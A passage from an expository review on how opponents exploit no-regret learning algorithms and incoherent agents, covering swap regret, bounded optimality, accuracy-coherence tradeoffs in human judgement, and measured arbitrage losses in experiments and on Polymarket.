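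She overbids whenever she bids 1 for an item worth less. In an ordinary first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, overbidding is weakly dominated because she loses money if she wins and gains nothing if she doesn't. It is not dominated here, because in the first half a bid of 1 is the only way to get the free item. In the second half, each such bid is a mistake, and given the seller's schedule, she would have been 1,500 better off if she had stopped overbidding after round 6,000. Braverman and colleagues point out that this is obvious only to someone who knows the schedule. The buyer can't tell whether the high prices are the new norm or an anomaly.

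With more options, the seller can take nearly all of the items' value. To get at least 90% of it, he can offer 59 options, each free for a while and then priced at 1 until the end. The first is free for 5% of the rounds, the next for 5% of the remaining rounds, and so on, so that one option becomes free whenever another becomes expensive. Suppose the item is worth 0.25 and an option has just been free for 400 rounds, which puts its running total 100 ahead of the next option's. Once the option costs 1, its total falls by 0.75 per round while the next one's rises by 0.25, so the lead lasts 100 rounds. The buyer pays 1 in each of those rounds, then switches to the next option for the rest of its 380-round free period. Over those 380 rounds, she has paid 100 for items worth 95 to her in total. If the item were worth 0.50, the lead would last 200 rounds and she would pay 200. The seller therefore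 charges her roughly what the items are worth without knowing her values or how often each one occurs.

Even so, the buyer ends up close to zero, because she could have bid 0 in every round and low regret guarantees that she does almost as well as if she had never traded. The seller takes her gains from trade, but he cannot pump money out of her indefinitely.

A buyer who never bids more than the item is worth to her keeps more. Suppose she can bid 0.25 or 0.50 and pays what she bids, but the seller accepts only the higher bid for the first 4,000 rounds. When the item is worth 1, she learns to bid 0.50 and keeps doing so to the end, although 0.25 would win in the last 8,000 rounds. The seller earns about 3,500. Braverman and colleagues prove that a first-price auction with a falling minimum bid is the seller's best strategy against buyers who never overbid. Its advantage over the best fixed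 price has no upper limit, but it grows very slowly as the range of values widens.

### Swap regret

When the item was worth 0.50, the buyer in the first example would have gained 500 instead of nothing if she had copied what she did when it was worth 0.25 and stopped at round 8,000. Braverman and colleagues use this idea to design a learning rule that also leaves the buyer with no regret for not acting as if the item were worth less to her. They prove that if the buyer uses this rule, no seller can earn significantly more than the best fixed price would bring.

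For games in general, the corresponding measure is swap regret. Ordinary regret compares the agent's record with playing one action throughout. Swap regret is the most she could have gained by replacing her actions according to a fixed rule, such as playing Middle whenever she played Right and leaving her other choices alone.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) gives a game in which the difference matters. In the version below, each cell lists the agent's payoff first, then the opponent's.

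| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.1, 0 | −1, −2 | 0, −2 |
| Bottom | −1, 0 | 1, −2 | 0, 2 |

Suppose first that the opponent, who chooses the row, has to announce a fixed mix of Top and Bottom, and the agent then plays her best response. If he plays Bottom more than half the time, she plays Middle and he gets −2. If he plays it half the time or less, he averages at most 0 whatever she does. The most he can earn by committing to a mix is therefore 0, which is called the game's Stackelberg value.

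Now suppose they play 10,000 rounds, and she always picks the action with the highest running total. He plays Top for the first 5,000 rounds, and Left builds up a total of 500. He then plays Bottom, which brings Left's total back to zero by round 5,500, and she switches to Right, whose total has stayed at zero. Middle would now give her 1 per round, but it is so far behind after the first half that it catches up only at the very end. He collects 2 in each of the last 4,500 rounds, or 9,000 in total.

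The agent earns nothing overall, and she would not have earned anything by playing only Middle or only Right, so her regret is zero. Her swap regret is 4,500, because playing Middle instead of Right would have earned her 1 more in each of 4,500 rounds.

Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can't average significantly more than the Stackelberg value against an agent with no swap regret. In the rounds where she played a particular action, such as Right, the opponent's moves form some mix. If another action would have done clearly better against that mix, she would have swap regret. So, apart from a negligible share of rounds, each of her actions is a best response to the mix he played against it, and the Stackelberg value is by definition the most he can average when she best responds to his mix. They also prove that he can always get about that much from any no-regret learner who has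 no weakly dominated actions.

Low ordinary regret is enough to protect an agent in two kinds of game. If the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, the opponent can gain only what the agent loses, and low regret limits the agent's losses. If the agent has only two actions, the only replacements are always playing one, always playing the other, and swapping them. The gain from swapping is the sum of the other two gains, so it is also small. The two-action case doesn't cover the buyer with two bids, because she chooses a bid for each of three values, which gives her eight policies.

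### What resistance costs

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2005 how to turn any no-regret rule into one with no swap regret. The agent runs a separate copy of the rule for each action and uses it to choose what to play in place of that action. She then finds probabilities for her actions that stay the same after these replacements, and scales each copy's payoffs by the probability of its action. Her swap regret is at most the sum of the copies' regrets.

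For three actions and 10,000 rounds with payoffs between 0 and 1, each copy's regret is at most 74, so her swap regret is at most about 222. Her payoffs in the game above range from −1 to 1, which doubles the limit to about 445. The opponent profits only when she plays Right, and his total from those rounds is exactly twice what she would gain by switching to Middle. He can therefore expect at most about 890, compared with the 9,000 he won before. The limit on swap regret rises with the number of actions. With 100 actions, this simple calculation gives no useful limit over 10,000 rounds, although sharper versions give tighter limits.

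In auctions, an agent may be able to avoid this loss by changing what she learns about. In *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026), the bidder learns what share of her values to assign to each bid, always assigning higher bids to higher values. Suppose her values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, she can bid 0 or 1, and the seller again gives the item away for half of 10,000 rounds and then charges 1. If she learned separately for each value, the seller would earn about 3,470, compared with 2,500 from the best fixed price.

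Under Zhao's method, the buyer learns a single cutoff and bids 1 only when her value is above it. In each round, her feedback is the difference between the price and the value at the cutoff. While the item is free, the cutoff falls towards zero. The closer it gets, the less she gains by lowering it further, so bidding 1 never builds up a large advantage from past rounds. When the price jumps to 1, she needs only about 240 rounds to raise the cutoff to 0.5. With multiplicative weights at the earlier learning rate, the seller earns about 400 in total. He would have earned far more by charging 0.50 throughout.

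Zhao proves that if bidders use any no-regret rule in this way, the seller can earn at most the revenue of the best single-round auction plus the bidders' total regret, even if he changes the auction's format every round. The result covers single-item auctions in which a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning and a bid of 0 costs nothing. All the bidders must use the method, and each must know the distribution of her own values and see what her other bids would have earned her.

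In many strategic situations, a strategy is a whole plan for different circumstances rather than a single action, and *swap regret* can then be defined in several ways. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) uses a version called profile swap regret and shows that an opponent cannot manipulate a learner who keeps it low. Zhao reports that efficient rules can keep it low, whereas an earlier rule for such games took exponential time.

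Protecting several agents at once is harder. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers independent sellers whose pricing programs all face the owner of an online marketplace. Even if each seller has no swap regret, the owner may gain by varying his strategy over time. The sellers randomise separately in each round, but their choices can become correlated over many rounds, for example, if two of them both play one action in even rounds and another in odd rounds.

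Collina and colleagues construct rules that protect the sellers jointly, but using them requires finding a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone) in every round. They prove that any fast set of rules that protected the sellers in every game, while keeping their ordinary regret low, would also give a fast way to find Nash equilibria, and most computer scientists think no such method exists.

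Budgets cause another problem, since money spent in one round is not available in the next. Without budgets, an agent can get low swap regret by making calibrated forecasts of the opponent's moves and choosing her best response to them. (Calibration means, for example, that the opponent plays Top in 30% of the rounds for which she gave it a 30% chance.) *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) finds that once the agent has a budget, calibration still prevents manipulation but no longer ensures low regret, so she needs separate methods for preventing manipulation and keeping regret low.

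The opponent faces computational limits too. Zhao cites a proof that finding a near-optimal manipulation of multiplicative weights is NP-hard in general. *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games* (2026) proves that optimal planning against replicator dynamics, a continuous-time counterpart of multiplicative weights, is NP-hard even in games only slightly more complicated than zero-sum games. But these results concern the best possible manipulation in the hardest games, and simpler manipulations can still work, as when the seller gave the item away and then charged for it, which required only two prices and a date for the change.

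### Whether to resist

Limiting an opponent's gains does not necessarily help the agent much. In the game with Top and Bottom, the agent earned nothing while the opponent took 9,000. If she had had no swap regret, he would have gained about zero, but his best fixed mixed strategies would have left her with at most 0.1 per round.

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, compare learning rules by how much the agent earns. They assume that the opponent knows the agent's rule and plays his best strategy against it, while the agent doesn't know the opponent's payoffs. One rule Pareto-dominates another if it earns the agent at least as much per round in the long run whatever the opponent's payoffs are, and more for some of those payoffs. They prove that multiplicative weights is Pareto-dominated in large classes of games, and that no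 rule Pareto-dominates a rule with no swap regret.

Their proofs describe each learning rule by its menu. Over many rounds, what both players earn depends only on how often each pair of actions occurs, and a rule's menu is the set of these frequencies that an opponent can bring about. If the agent has no weakly dominated actions, all rules with no swap regret have the same menu. It consists of the outcomes in which the opponent plays a fixed mix of actions and the agent gives a best response, together with all averages of these outcomes. Every other no-regret rule has a larger menu that contains this one.

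A larger menu can't hurt the opponent, but it can hurt or help the agent, depending on which outcome the opponent picks. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite models of contracts in which both sides do better when the agent uses a learning rule that the opponent can manipulate. They also find that the rule that dominates multiplicative weights is often not a no-swap-regret rule. They suggest that an agent with a good idea of what the opponent wants start from the smallest menu and add outcomes that would suit them both. As long as the additions keep her regret low, she still has that protection if she has misjudged the opponent.

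## Can an exploitable method do better than a coherent one?

An agent can sometimes earn more from a learning rule that an opponent can manipulate than from one that no opponent can manipulate. The same might be true of ways of forming credences and making choices. An agent with limited time and memory can use only some methods, and the one of those with the best results may leave her open to a sure loss.

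### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), proposed judging artificial agents by their results instead of their resemblance to an ideal. A "calculatively rational" agent, for example, resembles the ideal because it eventually reaches the choice that was right when it started thinking. But a chess program of this kind may take 10⁵⁰ times too long to find its move.

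Their alternative is bounded optimality. An agent consists of a machine and a program running on it. The program determines what the agent does after each series of observations, so the program and the environment together determine the whole history, which a utility function scores. The bounded-optimal program is the one that scores highest among all the programs the machine can run.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate their results with an automated mail sorter. In a simplified version, the best program depends on how often letters arrive. Suppose one program reads 99% of addresses correctly and takes two seconds per letter, while another reads 90% correctly and takes half a second. The slow program is better if a letter arrives every two seconds. If one arrives every second, the slow program misses every other letter and correctly sorts only 49.5%, so the fast program is better.

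Limits can leave agents better off than ideal ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperating is therefore a dominated strategy in a single round, and when ideal players know how many rounds they will play, their only equilibrium is constant defection. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that there is an equilibrium in which the players mostly cooperate if each is a simple machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

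The definition of bounded optimality doesn't mention coherence, so a coherent program is boundedly optimal only if no incoherent program that fits on the same machine does better.

### Cars, cities and cereal

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that bounded agents often have to give up some coherence to judge accurately and decide well. His main example, in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* (2024), is a choice between three cars with automatic transmission.

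| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating (stars) | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |

Suppose a buyer cares most about price and considers safety only to break ties. This method, lexicographic choice, never produces circular preferences, but it would have her give up three stars of safety to save a dollar. She can improve on it by ignoring price differences under $1,000 and safety differences of up to one star. However, her preferences among three options can now be circular. She might prefer A to B and B to C because the prices are close and safety decides, but prefer C to A because C is $1,200 cheaper.

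A dealer can exploit this circle. If the buyer has car C, she will pay $999 to exchange it for B and another $999 to exchange B for A. She will then accept $1,000 to exchange A for C, so she ends up with her original car and $998 less. Her choice also depends on which cars are for sale. She buys A if only A and B are available, but if C is there too, she rules out A as too expensive, then C as unsafe, and buys B.

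Thorstad finds the same pattern in judgements. Someone judging which of two cities is larger might check clues, such as whether each has an airport, from most to least reliable, and stop at the first one that favours either city. Waiting until one city is two clues ahead would probably make her more accurate, since a single misleading clue could no longer decide her answer. But Thorstad constructs an example in which this second method would lead her to rank three cities by size in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A.

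The new rules in both examples improve on a crude coherent rule, but a less crude coherent rule might do better still. If the car buyer valued each star at $600 and subtracted that from the price, the cars would cost her the equivalent of $16,600, $17,100 and $17,200. She would always prefer A to B and B to C, so no dealer could lead her through a cycle of trades. Thorstad replies that considering all the information is often infeasible, and he doubts that any quick fix would work without much effort or loss of accuracy. With two features, though, the fix takes only one multiplication and one subtraction per car. His argument is more convincing when there are dozens of features and the buyer has to look each one up.

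Thorstad identifies two general sources of the conflict. One is the variety of methods an agent uses. Suppose a shopper carefully compares muesli with granola, chooses muesli, and then buys it out of habit until her next review ten weeks later. Over those weeks, the muesli boxes shrink and the price rises. In the ninth week she still buys muesli, even with ten cents off the granola. In the tenth she compares them again and switches, although neither cereal has changed since the week before. An opponent who knew her routine could charge her ten cents to exchange granola for muesli one week and ten cents to reverse the exchange the next. A lexicographic shopper who looked only at quality would never reverse her choice, but she would keep buying the shrinking boxes. If muesli is now a worse buy by $1 a week, the lexicographic shopper loses $1 every week for as long as she shops, while the habitual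 shopper loses at most $10 before her review.

The other source is complexity. An agent who can use many kinds of information has to select some of it on each occasion, and one who can think hard has to decide when to do so. As a result, she may treat the same option differently at different times. Thorstad thinks this explains why researchers have documented more incoherence in people than in other animals, and no credible cases in plants. Thorstad observes in *Accuracy and Coherence* that finding incoherence in a rat is noteworthy. Part of the explanation may be that simple creatures have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves, and that psychologists have tested people far more often. Thorstad has a separate paper on this conflict, *The complexity-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, which Arvan (2025) announced as forthcoming in *Mind*.

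Thorstad argues that these claims are compatible with the theorem that incoherent credences are always accuracy-dominated, because the theorem compares finished sets of credences, whereas a bounded agent chooses between methods of producing them. More accurate credences exist, but the method that would produce them may take more effort or do worse on other questions.

### Estimating probabilities from ten samples

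A model of human judgement lets us calculate both the benefits and the drawbacks of an incoherent method. In *The Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) propose that people estimate a probability by calling to mind a sample of cases. The simplest estimate is the proportion of cases in which the event happened, but small samples tend to give extreme proportions. If none of ten remembered mornings was rainy, the estimate is zero, and someone who trusted it would sell bets on rain for nothing. The Bayesian sampler therefore adjusts the proportion using a generic prior, a standard assumption about how likely different probabilities are before any evidence comes in.

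If every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the best estimate after *S* successes in ten samples is (*S* + 1)/12. Suppose a woman remembers ten mornings, of which five were clear, three rainy and two dry but cloudy. Her estimates are 6/12, 4/12 and 3/12, which add up to 13/12. The sum is the same whatever she remembers, because she adds 1 to each of three counts that total ten. If an opponent sells her a bet on each kind of weather at her estimated probabilities, with a return of 1 for the winning bet, she pays 13/12, gets back 1 and loses 1/12 for certain. Her exploitability is 1/36, or about 0.028.

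Her estimates may still be more accurate than the raw proportions, which are coherent. Suppose each kind of weather really has probability 1/3. The variance of each count is 10 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 2.22, so the mean squared error of each raw proportion is 2.22/100 = 0.0222. Dividing by 12 instead of 10 reduces the variance to 2.22/144 = 0.0154. Her estimates are too high by 1/36 on average, but this constant error adds only 0.0008, which is less than the reduction in variance, so their mean squared error is 0.0162.

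Her advantage depends on the weather being hard to predict. If one kind of weather has probability 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, the raw proportions do better.

| Mean squared error per outcome | Probabilities of 1/3 each | Probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw proportion, *S*/10 (coherent) | 0.0222 | 0.0062 |
| (*S* + 1)/12 (incoherent) | 0.0162 | 0.0095 |
| (*S* + 2/3)/12 (coherent) | 0.0154 | 0.0087 |

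The rule in the last row beats the incoherent one whatever the weather. It lowers each of her estimates by 1/36, which gives the nearest coherent credences and improves her total Brier score by 3 × (1/36)² = 1/432. But to use it, she has to know how many outcomes are possible. She should add 1 to each count if there are two, 2/3 if there are three, and 1/2 if there are four. If she later splits rainy mornings into light and heavy rain, she must either change her estimate for clear mornings or remember to divide the 2/3 between the two kinds of rain.

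Suppose her memory is so limited that she must apply one formula to every proposition, using only the number of samples in which it was true. The only coherent formula is then the raw proportion. Let *f*(*S*) be her credence in a proposition that was true in *S* of the ten samples. If two incompatible propositions were true in *a* and *b* samples, their disjunction was true in *a* + *b*, so coherence requires *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*) = *f*(*a* + *b*). It follows that *f*(*S*) is *S* times *f*(1). Something that must be true is true in all ten samples, so *f*(10) is 1 and *f*(1) is 1/10. So if the three kinds of weather are equally likely, every coherent program on this machine is less accurate than the incoherent one, and the bounded-optimal program is incoherent.

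With a slightly better memory, she could use the coherent rule. Whether that is worth the effort depends on who offers her bets. Suppose someone offers her a bet returning £10 on each kind of weather, at prices picked at random between £0 and £10. Such offers cost an agent half her Brier score on average, so the coherent rule saves her an average of 10/864 of a pound, about 1.2 pence. An opponent who sells her all three bets at her own prices takes 83 pence. If using the coherent rule takes effort worth 5 pence each time, it is worthwhile only if she meets such an opponent at least once in about 21 occasions.

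Zhu and colleagues tested whether people estimate probabilities this way in two experiments. Their model predicted average judgements better than a rival that attributes the same distortions to noise. Which model better fits the spread of individual answers depends on how many samples we assume people draw.

### Circular choices that earn more

Random error can also make circular choices advantageous. In *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making* (2016), Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues combined three experiments with a model of how people weigh information that arrives piece by piece. In the model, which they call selective integration, people compare two options at each moment and give less weight to the lower value. Suppose three options have the following values at three moments, and a chooser halves the lower value in each comparison.

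| | First moment | Second moment | Third moment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Option B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Option C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

When she compares A with B, she scores A at 3 + 0.5 + 2 = 5.5 and B at 1 + 3 + 0.5 = 4.5. She prefers B to C and C to A by the same margin, although all three are equally good.

Halving helps because noise enters after the weighting, when she compares the two scores. Suppose that in three-quarters of her choices the better option has values 3, 3 and 1 and the worse one 2, 2 and 2. Halving raises the better option's lead from 1 to 2.5. In the remaining quarter, the better option has values 6, 3 and 3 and the worse one 3, 4 and 4, and halving turns a lead of 1 into a deficit of 0.5. Without noise, she would be right every time if she added up the values, but only 75% of the time with halving. If the comparison has normally distributed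 noise with a standard deviation of 2, she is right 69% of the time by adding up. With halving, she is right 89% of the time in the common case and 40% in the other, or 77% overall.

The published result has the same form. In computer simulations, selective integration produced more circular choices but also more money when the decision process was noisy, according to the University of Oxford's summary. Tsetsos and colleagues also found that people with more of this late noise relied more on selective integration, as one would expect if they had adapted to it.

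"Optimal" in their title means optimal for a particular model of the noise, mix of choices and family of ways to weight information. In the example above, if the two kinds of choice were equally common, halving would be right only 65% of the time and simple addition would be better. The calculation also doesn't include an opponent who picks the options to exploit the bias. Thorstad's *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* discusses the complaint that theories of bounded rationality depend too much on context. These results do depend on context, but in ways that can be stated and tested.

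Circular choices can be the best policy even without noise. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) models animals choosing food. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the foods in front of an animal can indicate what will be available soon, so an animal that maximises its rate of food gain may choose in a circle. Foods also take different amounts of time to handle, according to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*.

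An example with made-up numbers shows how these two facts combine. Food A gives 10 units of energy and takes 2 minutes to eat, B gives 16 and takes 4, and C gives 20 and takes 6. B grows only in the good season, when a minute spent looking for other food brings in 3.5 units. In the poor season, a minute brings in only 1. Subtracting the value of the time it takes to eat each food gives these net gains:

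| | Food A | Food B | Food C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good season | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Poor season | 8 | not available | 14 |

An animal that sees A and B chooses A, and one that sees B and C chooses B, because the presence of B means that time is valuable. If an animal sees only A and C, and treats the absence of B as a sign of the poor season, it chooses C.

A dealer could exploit this animal by carrying B around in the poor season. The animal would give up some energy to exchange C for B, then B for A and, once the dealer had hidden B, A for C. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, similarly distinguish how well a rule performs overall from the bad decisions it sometimes produces. Selection favours rules that work in an animal's usual surroundings, where such dealers are rare.

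### Are these agents coherent after all?

An economist might say that the animal's preferences were never circular, and would be right about the animal. Eating A in the good season and eating A in the poor season have different consequences, so they are different options, and the circle disappears once we treat them separately. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* makes the related point that an option's value depends on the chooser's state as well as the option's own properties. A hungry bird and a well-fed one may rank two foods differently without either being inconsistent.

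The reply works less well for the cereal shopper. Thorstad considers whether she has changed her preferences, but her tastes are the same, and she has learned nothing about either cereal since the previous week. We could say she prefers muesli in ninth weeks and granola in tenth weeks, but she would deny that the number of the week matters to her.

Another way to restore coherence is to include the effort of thinking in the utility function. The woman who remembered ten mornings may then be maximising utility when she chooses the formula (*S* + 1)/12, because the better formula isn't worth the extra effort. But this makes only her choice of method coherent. Her estimates still add up to 13/12, and she still loses 1/12 if she buys all three bets. Similarly, a policy of halving the lower value can maximise the expected earnings of the people with noisy decisions, even though an opponent can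 exploit them by leading them through a cycle of choices.

Claims about hidden effort also need a test, because they could otherwise excuse any behaviour. If effort explains the woman's incoherence, her incoherence should disappear when she is given a calculator that applies the better formula. If the car buyer still chose in a circle with the combined cost written on each windscreen, the effort of calculating it could not explain those choices.

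Researchers also disagree about whether incoherent choices are irrational when they result from the best available method. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), argue that coherence has limited value as a standard, partly because good adaptive rules can imply incoherence. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that when deliberation is more trouble than it is worth, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, reports that most theorists avoid this paradox by following Simon and counting an act as rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. Thorstad objects that this forces us to give the act and the method the same verdict, and prefers to assess them separately. On that approach, the woman can be right to use her formula and still make a mistake when she pays 13/12 for bets that return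 1.

### Deciding how long to think

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Savage's suspicion that trying to include the effort of thinking in a theory of rational choice would lead to paradox. One problem is a regress. In Thorstad's example, someone has to decide how much to save for retirement. Deliberating takes effort, so she first has to decide how to deliberate. That decision takes effort too, so she has to decide how to make it, and so on. Each level seems to improve on the one below by including effort that the lower level left out, but no level includes all the effort.

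Some economists have tried to show that the regress ends. Barton Lipman proved in 1991 that, under certain conditions, the series of problems converges to one that includes every option for thinking and acting, although this typically takes uncountably many steps. Philippe Mongin proved that, under other conditions, the rational choice at every level above a certain point eventually leads to the same act. If the person's savings decision meets Mongin's conditions, she could in principle save the amount those choices lead to without settling the higher questions. Thorstad objects that such long chains of problems are little like anything a bounded agent faces. The effort needed to solve each new level rises quickly, and the benefit soon shrinks.

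Russell and Subramanian think the difficulty comes from trying to optimise one decision at a time. I. J. Good had proposed maximising expected utility after allowing for the cost of deliberation. For a chess program, this means examining whichever positions lead to the best move within the time limit. But working out which positions those are may be harder than choosing a move. A program that uses a simple rule to choose positions will sometimes examine the wrong ones. The rule is hard to justify if we consider only that move, but it makes sense as part of a program that plays thousands of games.

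Bounded optimality avoids the regress because the agent doesn't have to prove that its program is the best one. The program is optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine, and evolution, training or a designer may have found it without the agent ever considering the question. Any thinking about how to think is part of the program, so the time it takes already counts against the program's score.

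*A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories* (2021) applies similar reasoning to the common view that people have one fast, error-prone system of thought and one slow, accurate system. Having more systems makes an agent more flexible but makes choosing between them harder. The best number therefore depends on how much the environment varies and how difficult that choice is. The difficulty of choosing also limits the variety of methods that Thorstad recommends.

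The designer still has to decide how long to search for a better program, but can use the result many times. Suppose it takes an hour, worth £30, to discover that the woman should add 2/3 instead of 1, and that the new rule then takes no extra effort. If no opponent is exploiting her, the rule saves 1.2 pence per set of bets and recovers the £30 after about 2,600 sets. If an opponent always is, it does so after 36. If she had to rediscover the rule each time, the search would never be worth an hour at these stakes.

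## What losses have been measured in people, markets and language models?

The woman who estimated the weather from ten remembered mornings lost 83 pence to an opponent who knew her method, and about a penny per set of bets to anyone else. How much a real agent should worry about incoherence therefore depends on how often such opponents appear and how much they take. Some researchers calculate an agent's potential loss from its stated credences or preferences, without anyone trading. Others record the money an opponent took, or measure how badly an incoherent agent does at a task when nobody is betting against it. The results can differ widely, because an agent may have a large potential loss that nobody ever collects.

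### People who trade with an arbitrageur

Arkes and colleagues looked for evidence that incoherence costs people money. None of the 107 articles they found on money pumps and Dutch books showed a person repeatedly losing money through circular preferences among three or more options. This is weak evidence that people are safe, since researchers seldom try to exploit anyone. For example, the households whose supermarket purchases violated the axiom of revealed preference could have lost money, but nobody offered them the trades that would have caused the loss.

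Experimenters have taken money from people with preference reversals, which are conflicts between how people choose and how they set prices. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic used a pair of gambles that shows the pattern. One gives a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The other gives an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Their average payoffs are almost the same, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people choose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one.

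Suppose someone prefers the safer of two gambles but prices it at $3 and the riskier one at $5. An arbitrageur, a trader who profits from inconsistent prices, sells her the riskier gamble for $5, lets her swap it for the safer one, and buys that from her for $3. She now has no gamble and is $2 poorer. This works only if she is willing to buy as well as sell at her stated prices. If $5 is only the least she would accept for a gamble she already owned, she can refuse the first trade.

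Arkes and colleagues found 1,036 articles on preference reversals and the principle they violate, but only four tested whether reversals cost people money. These were experiments by Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), Chu and Chu (1990), Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), and Cherry and Shogren (2007).

| Experiment | Before arbitrage | After arbitrage |
|---|---|---|
| Berg and colleagues | Few reversals | As many reversals, but each cost 39% less on average |
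| Chu and Chu, at most two arbitrage trades | 39 reversals | 5 reversals |
| Chu and Chu, no limit on trades | 55 reversals | 1 reversal after three trades |
| Cherry and colleagues | Reversals in 33% of cases | Half as many after three rounds, under 5% after nine |
| Cherry and Shogren | Not given in the review | 2 of 54 people still reversing after three rounds |

The review reports changes in behaviour rather than the dollars each person lost, but people changed quickly enough to limit their losses. If the person described above lost $2 each round and stopped after three rounds, she would lose $6. The participants studied by Berg and colleagues kept reversing, but the average cost of a reversal fell by about 39%, which would reduce her loss per round from $2 to $1.22.

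Experience reduces reversals less reliably when there is no arbitrageur. Arkes and colleagues cite one auction experiment in which reversals became much rarer over five repetitions, and another, with real money, in which they did not become rarer over six. In a third experiment, market experience eliminated the usual reversal but made the opposite one more common.

These experiments also make the loss easier to notice than a skilled opponent would, because the experimenter runs the same cycle of trades several times in one session. Someone who wanted to keep profiting could spread the trades over months or hide them among others. Most of the people who chose dominated combinations by judging decisions one at a time avoided the mistake once they saw the totals, which a patient opponent would not show them.

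### How competition can protect an irrational trader

People who never learn may still have some protection if several opponents compete to exploit them. David Laibson and Leeat Yariv's 2007 working paper *Safety in Markets* argues that a single seller can exploit a customer with inconsistent preferences, but rival sellers will undercut each other until the exploitation is no longer profitable.

Jones, whose ice cream preferences run in a circle, paid $1 for a swap that cost the seller nothing. A rival could have offered her the same swap for 50 cents, and another for 10 cents. In a competitive market, each flavour has a single price, and a swap costs the difference between two prices. Suppose a pint of vanilla costs $3, strawberry $4 and chocolate $5. Jones pays $1 to move from vanilla to strawberry and $1 to move on to chocolate, but she gets $2 back when she returns to vanilla. The price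 differences around any circle add up to zero, so she loses time but no money.

Competition protects people with incoherent credences in the same way. The careless woman would pay 0.60 for a bet on rain and 0.60 for a bet on no rain. Any seller can supply both bets at a cost of exactly 1, so competing sellers will push the two prices down until they total 1. If the sellers know the local climate, even the newcomer who is overconfident about dry weather will pay only what a bet on it is worth, about 0.10.

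Laibson and Yariv's theorem covers consumers whose utility is a sum of separate amounts for each period and who may be wrong about their own future choices. It describes a market in equilibrium, after competition has removed all the easy profits. In a real market, arbitrageurs have to find the inconsistent prices, and they need some profit to make the search worthwhile.

### What arbitrageurs took on Polymarket

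Polymarket is an online market where people trade shares in future events. A YES share pays $1 if the event happens, and a NO share pays $1 if it doesn't. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) used Polymarket's public trade records to study 17,218 yes-or-no questions that closed between April 2024 and April 2025.

The researchers looked for three kinds of arbitrage. The first was buying YES and NO on the same question for less than $1 in total, or selling both for more. The second was making the same trade with YES on every question in a set that covered all the possible results of one event, such as the candidates in an election. The third used separate markets with linked results, such as one on which party would win a state and another on its winning margin. To find linked markets, they had a language model work out which combinations of answers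 were possible for 46,360 pairs of markets that closed on the day of the 2024 US election. An automatic check reduced these to 374 candidates, and 13 of those passed a check by hand.

Potential profits were common. For 7,051 of the questions, the YES and NO prices at some point added up to at least five cents less than $1. But when nobody traded a share, Saguillo and colleagues kept using its last price for up to two and a half hours. So some of these gaps may come from combining a current price with an old one at which nobody was still willing to trade.

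To measure the money actually taken, they grouped each user's trades into windows of about an hour and looked for complete sets acquired at a profit.

| Where the arbitrage took place | Profit taken |
|---|---|
| YES and NO on one question | $10.6 million |
| Several questions about one event | $29.0 million |
| Linked markets | $0.1 million |

Saguillo and colleagues put arbitrageurs' total profit at $39.6 million, slightly less than the sum of the separate figures. The most successful account made $2.0 million from 4,049 transactions, or about $500 per transaction, and the top ten accounts took about a fifth of the total. Users traded more than $3.7 billion during the 2024 elections alone, so over the whole year arbitrageurs took at most about one cent for every dollar traded. Saguillo and colleagues estimate that users took only about 1% of the potential profit from single questions about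 the election.

Some of the $39.6 million may not have been a sure profit when the traders began. Suppose someone buys YES for $0.40, news arrives, and 40 minutes later she buys NO for $0.50. She is now certain to gain $0.10, but until the second purchase she was betting on YES. If the news had gone the other way, she might have ended up with a set that cost more than $1, which would not have counted as arbitrage. The method also counts sets that leave out very unlikely outcomes, so some of these sets could have lost money.

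*Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) applies a much stricter test to trades on Polymarket events listed up to the end of 2025. It considers only sets of mutually exclusive outcomes, and most of its estimate comes from trades that use a tool for converting one group of shares into another. Suppose exactly one of three candidates, A, B and C, will win. A NO share on A and a NO share on B together pay $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins. The tool exchanges this pair for $1 in cash plus a YES share on C, which has the same payoff. If the two NO shares cost $0.55 and $0.60, and a YES share on C sells for $0.20, a trader can spend $1.15 and receive $1.20 within seconds.

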